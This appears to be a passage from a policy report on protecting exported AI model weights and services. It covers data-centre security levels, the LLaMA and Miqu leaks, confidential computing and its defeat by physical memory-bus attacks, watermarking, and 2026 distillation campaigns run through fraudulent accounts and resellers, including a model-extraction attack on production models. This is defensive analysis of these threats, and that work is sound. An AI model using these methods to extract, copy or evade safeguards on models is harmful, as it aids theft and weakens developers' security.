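A seller may rent space abroad in a building that also houses other companies' machines. Lawfare warns that American regulators have no jurisdiction over such sites, and advises companies handling frontier AI to at least find out who else uses the building. A company that chooses a data centre in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur purely on price could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves. Access rules, staff screening and inspection of incoming hardware make an intrusion harder but don't rule it out.

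**Equipment.** The building's owner or a local utility may already have chosen the power, cooling and network equipment before the seller arrives. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, describes Chinese-made hardware as especially risky but says hardware from elsewhere can also be vulnerable. It notes that stolen weights could leave through the networks technicians use to manage equipment, as well as through the main connection. Limiting traffic on the main connection therefore gives little protection if a cooling contractor has a separate, unmonitored connection.

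Each site needs backups and updates, which create further copies of the weights, sometimes in transit. RAND counts a less secure second copy as a separate attack route, so a backup in a cheap local storage centre could let thieves bypass the main site's security.

A seller can use the levels to rule sites out, starting with the strongest thief it needs to stop:

| Thief | Lowest suitable level | What to check abroad |
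|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic outsider | SL2 | Whether the operator encrypts and tracks every copy, including backups |
| Criminal group or insider | SL3 | Who hires and vets the staff, and whether one person can act alone |
| Third state on a routine operation | SL4 | Suppliers, neighbours and every connection out of the building |
| Third state on a top-priority operation | SL5 | Whether the buyer can work with an isolated network and fixed software |
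| Host state | None is enough by itself | Legal powers, the intelligence services' record, and who controls the decryption keys |

RAND leaves it to the user to decide which thieves to guard against. A state that would never make stealing a narrow commercial model a top priority might do so for a model that finds unknown flaws in software. A rented data hall with a shared entrance and a locally hired night shift is a poor place to keep such a model, even if the hall meets every ordinary commercial standard.

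### How secure developers are in practice

A foreign site will often depend on the developer's systems for updates, keys and staff accounts, so weaknesses at home can expose the weights abroad. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most leading AI companies had nearly finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her own impression, and she said nobody stated these levels publicly.

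In the undated essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, reviewed Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's published policies for handling dangerous models. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was reviewing the second version of each policy, and either company may have promised more since.

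In the same period, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a report that concluded neither existing data centres nor AI companies could prevent the most capable states from stealing weights. Nevo wrote that no facility could make full use of leading AI systems while defending them against a state's top-priority operations. These judgements predate RAND's SL5 design, but a design alone does not make existing sites safer.

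### Known thefts and the Khanna letters

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a leak that Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither case involved a state breaking into a guarded foreign data centre, so they are weak evidence of how well such a site would withstand an attack.

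Companies that spend heavily on security have also lost other technical secrets to theft. RAND mentions Operation Aurora, in which hackers used deceptive messages to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies, and the hacking group Lapsus$'s theft of Microsoft source code, which Microsoft confirmed in March 2022. Thiergart described a more recent case, which she dated to 2024, in which a Google engineer used his access as an employee to take more than 500 documents about chip design.

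In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He argued that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model, and that a hostile group outside any government could endanger humanity with one.

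The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters. Alper also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on their systems' answers. Few cases of stolen weights are known, Alper adds.

The small number of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and a company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet.

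It would be equally wrong to assume that many secret thefts have happened. Potential thieves may have found it cheaper to train an imitation on a model's answers, or to wait a few months for an open model of similar quality. Data on failed attempts, which Khanna requested, would help distinguish these explanations. If the companies detected hundreds of serious attempts and stopped them early, their defences would look better than if they had detected almost none.

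### Why know-how is harder to guard

The Google documents belong to the category of techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. In a separate RAND study of this category in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 attack routes and proposed five security levels, modelled on those for weights.

The size of model weights helps the defender. As IAPS observes, nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A useful training technique, by contrast, may fit into a few lines of code, and an employee can reveal it in a short chat or by leaving it on a screen, which a limit on outgoing data cannot prevent.

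Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete technique. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary business security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separated networks and controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These measures could slow research, because researchers normally work by sharing ideas.

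A seller can avoid some of this danger by keeping its training code, research notes and researchers at home, since staff at the foreign site only have to run the finished model. The danger increases if the contract includes joint development, or if senior engineers spend months abroad adapting the model. A state with capable developers may learn more from those engineers than from the weights.

### Whether SL4 and SL5 are worth the cost

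Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build, and he expects the US government to own them. He suggests starting with small sites that only run finished models. These sites would presumably cost much less, but the restrictions on staff, software and connections would remain.

The experts RAND consulted did not agree that such spending makes sense. Some thought SL3 was enough to keep out any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Either view makes the upper levels look like a waste of money, and outsiders can't easily test either one because the relevant attacks remain secret.

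The second view weakens the case for SL4 less than it seems to. A state can run many routine operations but few top-priority ones, so most states will not target a site that can defeat routine operations unless its model is exceptionally valuable. This deterrent may be weaker than the price of an attack suggests because, as RAND points out, states reuse the tools they develop, which makes the next operation much cheaper than the first.

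Delaying a theft is also useful, even if the thief eventually succeeds. Open models soon catch up, so a general-purpose model that stays secure for a year may hardly be worth stealing by then. A military model trained on secret data may keep its value much longer, which makes the case for protecting it at SL5 stronger.

SL5 also has to suit the buyer's work. RAND's design might suit an emergency command centre that can accept fixed software and an isolated room. It would not suit a bank that expects frequent updates and remote support, so the seller would do better to run the model in its home country and sell the bank access to it.

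## Keeping the buyer from copying or moving the weights

Guards, vetted staff and monitored connections protect model weights from outsiders, but a buyer that runs the model in its own building already has access to the weights. Even if the buyer intends to keep its promises, an employee may break them. Two of the best-known leaks of model weights began with copies that the developer had chosen to share.

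### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose largest version has 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a licence for non-commercial research. The next month a user of the message board 4chan posted the weights as a torrent, which lets people download files from one another's computers. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

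The link spread quickly, and several torrents soon offered the model. CyberScoop reports that somebody asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests, and at least one GitHub page carrying the model went offline. But a torrent has no central host that could remove the model. The largest version takes up only 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so anyone could keep it on an ordinary disk.

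A model called Miqu appeared on 4chan in January 2024. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published, in most tests. VentureBeat reports that some users suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised (compressed by storing its numbers less precisely).

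Mistral could confront the customer and withhold later models, but it could not recall the file. The damage was probably small, since Mensch called the model old and said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly".

A contract binds the buyer, but any employee who can read the weights can leak them. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.999^200). With 20 employees, it would be about 2%. The 1-in-1,000 rate is invented, but limiting access to the weights is clearly a cheap precaution for any buyer. A seller that wants more protection has to deliver the model in a form that nobody at the buyer can read.

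### How a sealed machine protects the file

Suppose a seller installs a server in the health ministry from the earlier example. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can use confidential computing to run a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights. This protection has four steps, and the seller can add a fifth by making the key expire.

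The seller encrypts the weights before shipping them, so a courier who copies the drive, or a technician who later copies the ministry's storage, gets a file that is useless without the key. This protection works only if the seller keeps the key somewhere else and leaves no readable copies behind, including in backups.

When the server starts, it uses remote attestation to prove what it is running. The hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of each program it loads and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. Any change to a program changes its fingerprint. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia fuses an identifying key into each of its AI chips. The chips start only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. The main processor and the AI chips each produce a report, and the seller checks both against a list of approved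 fingerprints.

Attestation is meant to ensure that the weights go to the intended program on a genuine chip, not to an altered program that saves a readable copy. It depends on the chip maker keeping its signing keys secret, because anyone who obtained them could forge a report. The report will match even if the approved program has a flaw that exposes the weights, so the seller needs to have the program audited before approving it. The seller should also send a new random number with each request, so that the server can't answer with an old report. Inspectors who visit later can use the same kind of report as evidence.

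If the reports match, the seller releases the key, encrypted so that only the protected part of the server can open it. The seller can refuse if the ministry has changed the software or stopped paying. There may be many encrypted copies of the weights, but the seller has a record of every machine that has received a key. This restores some of the ability to count that the seller lost when it replaced equipment with a file. This step depends on the security of the seller's key server, because a bribed employee who could add a fingerprint to the approved list could send the key to a program built to steal the weights.

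The model then runs in protected memory that the server's operating system and administrators cannot read. The hardware decrypts the weights there because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, computing on encrypted data isn't yet practical at the speed and scale AI requires. The hardware also turns off debugging tools that could reveal the memory's contents. The protection depends on the chips having no exploitable flaw and on the approved program never sending the weights out.

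Finally, the key can expire unless the seller renews it. With a 90-day key, a ministry that breaks the contract or moves the server abroad can no longer use the model after at most 90 days. The server needs a clock that the ministry cannot set back. It must also prevent the ministry from restoring an earlier state in which the key was still valid, or cloning the protected area so that one authorisation works on two machines.

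Researchers have built some of these safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Wilde and colleagues that uses about 750 additional lines of code to provide trusted time, protection against restoring old states, and secure migration to new hardware. Migration interrupted service for 0.7 seconds in tests on protected areas holding up to 16 kilobytes of data. Sixteen kilobytes is far too little for a model's weights but ample for a key and an expiry date, and the weights could stay encrypted on disk until the new machine loads them.

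An expiring key can cut off only weights that are still inside the sealed system. If somebody has extracted a readable copy, that copy will still run after the key expires.

Sealing also creates a problem for the buyer, because the ministry's administrators cannot inspect the memory of a program running in their own building. The ministry can use the same technology to confirm which program is handling its patient records, but it can learn what the program does with them only through an audit. It therefore has good reason to insist on choosing or approving the auditor.

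Some buyers ask for readable weights because they want to adapt the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions a possible compromise called DistilLock, which keeps the seller's model in a protected area on the customer's device and uses it to train another model there. The customer gets a model suited to its own work without seeing the original weights or sending its data away. The seller would still have to decide how good an imitation to allow.

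### Supported chips and the cost in speed

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with its Hopper generation and kept it in Blackwell. It lists the H100, H200, H800, H20 and B200 among the supported chips. The server also needs a main processor with matching features, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend AMD's newer version, SEV-SNP, because it also protects against tampering with memory. The ministry's existing servers may lack this hardware, so a seller can't count on using confidential computing on them.

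Both parties also have to trust Nvidia. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. That may trouble a foreign buyer that wants to depend less on American suppliers, even if it trusts the model's seller.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured how much the protection slows a single H100 by running a small Mistral model and a larger Qwen model on the same class of cloud machine, with and without protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) also tested the H100 and found a smaller slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and ordinary runs on one server with eight B200 chips.

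| Test | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Answering requests | 15.0% fewer tokens per second for the small model, 17.5% for the larger one |
| Chrapek and colleagues, H100 | Answering requests | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, well configured | Answering requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s, well configured | Answering requests | About 1.5% |
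| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, well configured | Answering requests | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues give the loss as 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide it by the protected speed, which shows how much extra capacity a buyer would need to make up for it. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity at first and then testing the buyer's own workload. Users also waited 21.8% longer for the first token from the small model and 27.8% longer from the larger one.

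Most of the performance loss comes from moving data and instructions. The AI chips calculate at nearly full speed, but the server has to encrypt traffic between them and the main processor and, on Blackwell, between the AI chips themselves. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that sent the chip about 181 instructions for each step of generating text. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them together. They found performance losses of 30–40% with software that had not been adjusted for protected running. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss shrank as the chip handled more or longer requests at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

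The B200 results matter most for large models. The 1-terabyte model from the earlier example would fit on six B200s, which have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, so its normal operation would include encryption between the chips. But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected system takes. Nvidia also reports a minimal loss of speed on Blackwell, but that too is a supplier's own measurement. Most ministries would accept even the H100 figures from Wang and colleagues, so lost speed is unlikely to be the main reason a buyer rejects sealed hardware.

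### The limits of protection when the buyer has the machine

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company does not design its protection to withstand this type of physical attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix.

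The makers' position is reasonable for the cloud market they had in mind. Cloud customers mainly want protection from other customers and from the cloud company's administrators and software, and they can rely on the company to keep strangers away from its machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards protection that barely slows the computer, even if it is less resistant to physical attack. It concludes that a customer has to judge the machine's location separately from the attestation report. In a sale of sealed hardware, the machine is with the buyer, who is the party the seller wants to keep out.

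A buyer only has to extract the weights once to have a readable copy for good. It can then return the server to normal and keep renewing its key, and the seller may never suspect anything. If an army loses such a machine in battle, its captor has the same opportunity to extract the weights.

Few health ministries employ people who could carry out such an attack, and one that depends on the seller for updates and repairs has much to lose by trying. A state intelligence service has the staff, can practise on machines it buys elsewhere, and may need to succeed only once. How much harder the protection makes copying therefore depends heavily on who the buyer is and who might help it.

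Sellers can add physical protection by putting the server in a locked cage under their own guards and cameras, which makes the arrangement much more like local hosting. They can also fit sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the case, though people skilled at bypassing such sensors need to test them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that protected execution has to include defences against physical attack at RAND's two highest security levels.

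*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a sturdier device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant casing, without general-purpose software, and would accept only a few kinds of request. The agenda ranks the idea eighth in importance. A seller can't yet base a contract on the module, and it would probably be awkward to update or adapt because it would accept so few kinds of request.

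### Checking where the chips are

Sealing prevents copying as long as the seal holds. A location check only shows that a machine may have moved, but the seller can then refuse to renew the machine's key.

The usual way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long a signed answer takes to come back. A signal covers at most 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a landmark in Nairobi within four thousandths of a second, the number and the answer together travelled at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the city.

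That would rule out a move to Dubai, but the circle around Nairobi also includes Kampala and part of northern Tanzania. The check therefore can't show that the ministry's server is still in Kenya, let alone in the right building. Signals in ordinary fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the direct route, so a chip that hasn't been moved can look farther away than it is. A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a buyer can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow answer may only mean that the network is busy. Several landmarks around the site would help, provided that the buyer doesn't control them.

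The method also depends on the buyer being unable to extract the chip's signing key. With the key, another computer near the landmark could answer while the real chip ran somewhere else. An air-gapped server cannot take part, so someone has to check its location in person. A satellite receiver inside the case is a weak substitute because a buyer can feed it false signals.

A location check also shows only where a chip is, so it can't detect copied weights. The Institute for Progress's recommendation to build such checks into chips makes sense for detecting smuggled hardware. But a buyer with a readable copy of the weights can leave the original server where the contract requires and run the copy on other chips, and the location check would then falsely reassure the seller.

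### Marking each buyer's copy

Marking the weights helps the seller trace a leaked copy to the buyer it came from. Before delivery, the seller makes small changes to the weights that are different for each buyer and hardly affect how the model works. It could slightly alter a secret selection of the weights, or train each copy to answer certain secret questions in an unusual way. The seller records which mark each buyer received and checks for the marks if a suspicious copy turns up.

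The mark needs more digits than it takes to tell the buyers apart, because an unrelated model could match a short mark by chance. Six binary digits can distinguish 64 buyers, but a mark of 64 binary digits has about 18 billion billion possible values. The seller can then recognise a buyer's copy even if several digits have changed, with almost no risk that a chance match will implicate the wrong customer.

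Whoever leaks a copy may change it first, deliberately or not. Fine-tuning alters the weights and quantisation rounds them, so a mark hidden in tiny differences may disappear. The seller should test whether its mark survives both before relying on it. Two buyers who compare their copies can also find where the weights differ and change them. Secret questions are harder to discover this way, and the seller can put them to an online service it suspects of running a leaked copy without having the file.

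The Miqu case shows the limits of a watermark. The watermark did not stop the customer's employee from leaking the model, or anyone else from downloading it. Mensch knew that the leak had come from a customer, but it is unclear whether he learned this from the watermark. A watermark is also useless until the seller finds the copy, which may happen soon if the file is posted on 4chan but may never happen if it passes between two intelligence services.

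Tracing a copy to a buyer does not establish who was responsible. A thief may have stolen the file from the buyer, or somebody may have taken it from the seller's own archive. The seller can strengthen its evidence by giving an independent party a dated record of the marks before delivery and by deleting its own copy of each marked file. The contract should require the buyer to keep access logs and cooperate with an investigation. Using a separate mark for each of the buyer's sites would also help identify where the copy came from.

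Marking each buyer's copy of the weights works best when the buyer fears being identified as the source of a leak. A company that wants future versions and has assets a court can seize has good reason to guard its copy. A government has much less reason if it can ignore the lawsuit or if its own security service wanted the leak.

### Which means are enough for which buyer

The seller has to consider how much the buyer would gain from a readable copy, and whether anyone could work on the machine undisturbed. An allied health ministry with a narrow model for summarising records has little to gain, while a commercial buyer with close ties to a rival developer may gain a lot. The buyer's honesty matters less in a country whose government may seize the machine. If a model would be dangerous if leaked, the seller should choose the column to the right of the one it would otherwise use.

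| Means | Trusted buyer with little motive | Untrusted buyer | Hostile host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and a marked copy of readable weights | Usually enough for a narrow or older model | Not enough; the mark may identify the buyer after the damage | Not enough; the state can ignore a lawsuit |
| Sealed hardware with attestation and key release | Enough; it also stops careless or disloyal employees | Not enough if the buyer can work on the machine undisturbed | Not enough |
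| Expiring keys, added to sealed hardware | Useful for ending the contract cleanly | Worth adding; they limit the use of a machine that the buyer moves | Stop a seized machine at the next renewal, unless the state has extracted the weights |
| Location checks, added to expiring keys | Rarely needed | Worth adding if the buyer might move the machine | Weak; the state can keep the machine in place and run a copy elsewhere |
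| Sealed hardware under the seller's own guard | Rarely worth the cost | Usually enough | Not enough; the state can overrule or remove the guards |
| Weights stay in the seller's country | Needed only if a leak would be very harmful | Enough to keep the file from the buyer | The only arrangement here that keeps the file out of the state's physical reach |

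## Keeping remote users from copying or passing on the system

A seller that keeps the weights in its own country still sends the model's answers abroad and gives foreign customers accounts. A rival developer can train its own model on the answers. A customer can resell or lend its account, and a company the seller would turn away can buy access through a subsidiary or an intermediary.

### How distillation works

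In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Given a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the teacher's next token was given a probability of p, the student's error on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3 and a probability of 0.8 gives an error of 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error.

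A teacher model can also grade answers or write exercises for the model being trained. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

Distillers especially want the reasoning that the teacher model writes out before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach that answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. This may be because distillation improved the models' general reasoning.

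The student is still a different model with its own weights, and may do badly on subjects the prompts did not cover. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the student. But closing the distiller's accounts does not affect a student that has finished training.

Remote users could once recover some of a hosted model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. Because there are far more tokens than numbers in the internal state, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the size of the state and, up to a mathematical transformation, the layer itself. The attack did not recover the earlier layers. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that had exposed the scores,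 and the large campaigns of 2026 targeted answers and reasoning instead of weights.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train the next generation of its R1 chatbot. OpenAI said it had found new methods for getting past its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). It also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that masked the source, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to passages quoted by The News. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

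Eleven days later, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

In September Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. The daily averages below are simple division, and assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

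| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts, while Z.AI rotated through only 273 in one ten-day operation. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime of obtaining exchanges through resellers, bringing the number of developers it had accused to seven.

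These figures cannot be added up to give a grand total. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cites an earlier disclosure in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table. SCSP stresses that the counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

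Anthropic says it based its attributions on network addresses and details attached to requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also reports that it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the attributions more credible, but outsiders cannot check them without the logs.

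The US government backed the accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Their chronology is careless in places. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but that would still be after the stated dates.

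EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

### How much distillation helped

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the company could not precisely quantify the improvement but considered it meaningful and substantial. The agencies go further, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Scale shows how much the developers wanted the data, but it is weaker evidence of how much they gained.

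If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain about 300 billion. A large model may train on something like 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many, so Alibaba would still have had to do nearly all the basic training itself. Distillation could instead shorten the later stage, when a developer teaches a trained model to reason, write code and use tools. Klein considers this stage increasingly important to staying ahead.

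A fairly small amount of good data can make a difference there. In its paper on R1 (2025), DeepSeek described improving smaller open models with about 800,000 examples produced by R1. Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. By that standard, MiniMax had more than enough data by February, while the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek look modest.

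Benchmarks give mixed evidence on how much distillation helped China catch up. Using Epoch AI's index, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap was smallest only a few months after the earliest campaigns the agencies describe, and it later widened while reported distillation continued. This fits poorly with the idea that distillation was the main reason China caught up, although American developers may simply have moved faster in 2025. SCSP credits Chinese developers with real engineering progress and says benchmark scores cannot separate it from the effect of distillation. An analysis in Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, which is compatible with SCSP's view.

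An exporter cares most about protecting particular abilities. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to distil Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Z.AI then turned to another American developer's top model and the older Claude Opus 4.6 because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. A seller's good defences may only push the distiller to a competitor's model or to one of the seller's own older models.

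### Resold and borrowed accounts

Proxy services, known in China as transfer stations, open accounts in bulk and sell access to people whom the developer does not serve. The developer cannot tell from the name on such an account who is using it. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

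Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Anthropic describes an extortion group that used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. When a buyer lends out its login, the misuse is harder to spot, because the seller may see only a few more requests on different subjects, as it would if the buyer had hired more staff.

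Resale can also supply data for distillation. Some proxy operators save their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. SenseTime did not have to send those requests itself, so a developer that looked only for SenseTime's own accounts would have missed them.

People who use an intermediary can be victims too. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted camera footage of one person's movements in Chengdu. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, including some that exposed working login details for a Russian government database. A health ministry that buys cheap access through a reseller runs the same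 risk with patient records. It can ask for a contract that names the company running the model and bars intermediaries from keeping its data, but it may have no way to check compliance.

### Subsidiaries and intermediaries

Blocking customers in China does not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore from opening an account. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by barring organisations, wherever they operate, whose ownership puts them under the control of a country it does not serve. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

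Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. The Chinese company's share of the German firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's reference to control suggests that the German firm is barred, but a seller that multiplied the percentages would give it access.

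A rule based on who could give the orders excludes the German firm even if it has no contact with Chinese developers and wants only a chatbot for its customers. The same rule misses a firm with no Chinese shareholders that resells access to a Chinese developer. It may also miss a Chinese investor who holds 40% of the shares and can appoint the managers, if the seller checks only the percentage.

Hidden ownership is even harder to deal with. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that it was meant to harvest exchanges. This is plausible but not certain, because a company that only wanted to profit from demand for American models might offer the same selection.

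Legitimate intermediaries can also hide users from the developer. Cloud platforms and routing services combine requests from many customers, so the developer may see only the intermediary's account. The developer can require the intermediary to check its own customers and keep a separate identifier for each one, so that one user can be blocked without cutting off the others. The November 2026 rule on remote access already gives chip suppliers a reason to ask data centres who owns their customers.

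### Know-your-customer checks

A useful check on a company covers its registration, its ultimate owners, who is paying, and what it plans to do with the service. The seller should repeat the check when the owners change or when use grows far beyond the original plan. A three-month-old consultancy that wants millions of requests a day warrants more questions than a national health ministry, which is easy to verify.

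Anthropic asks users for identity documents when it sees signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened verification for its education, security research and start-up programmes, which it says distillers often exploited to set up accounts.

These checks can shut out people who lack an accepted document or have good reason not to give one to a foreign company, such as a journalist in an authoritarian country. They don't catch someone who passes under a real name and then rents out the account. They also don't show the nationality of a company's employees, which was the problem Anthropic faced after the June 2026 letter.

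### Limits on volume and detection of patterns

At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each of its 3,500 accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. With a cap of 200 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 15,000 accounts to keep up that pace. That would have raised its costs, but one proxy network already had more than 20,000 accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account over several weeks or months. Over 30 days, that is 22 a day, which a busy employee might easily send.

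Low caps therefore do more harm to honest customers with heavy workloads, such as a bank that sorts thousands of documents every night. A seller can raise the cap for customers it has verified, which gives customers a reason to accept the checks.

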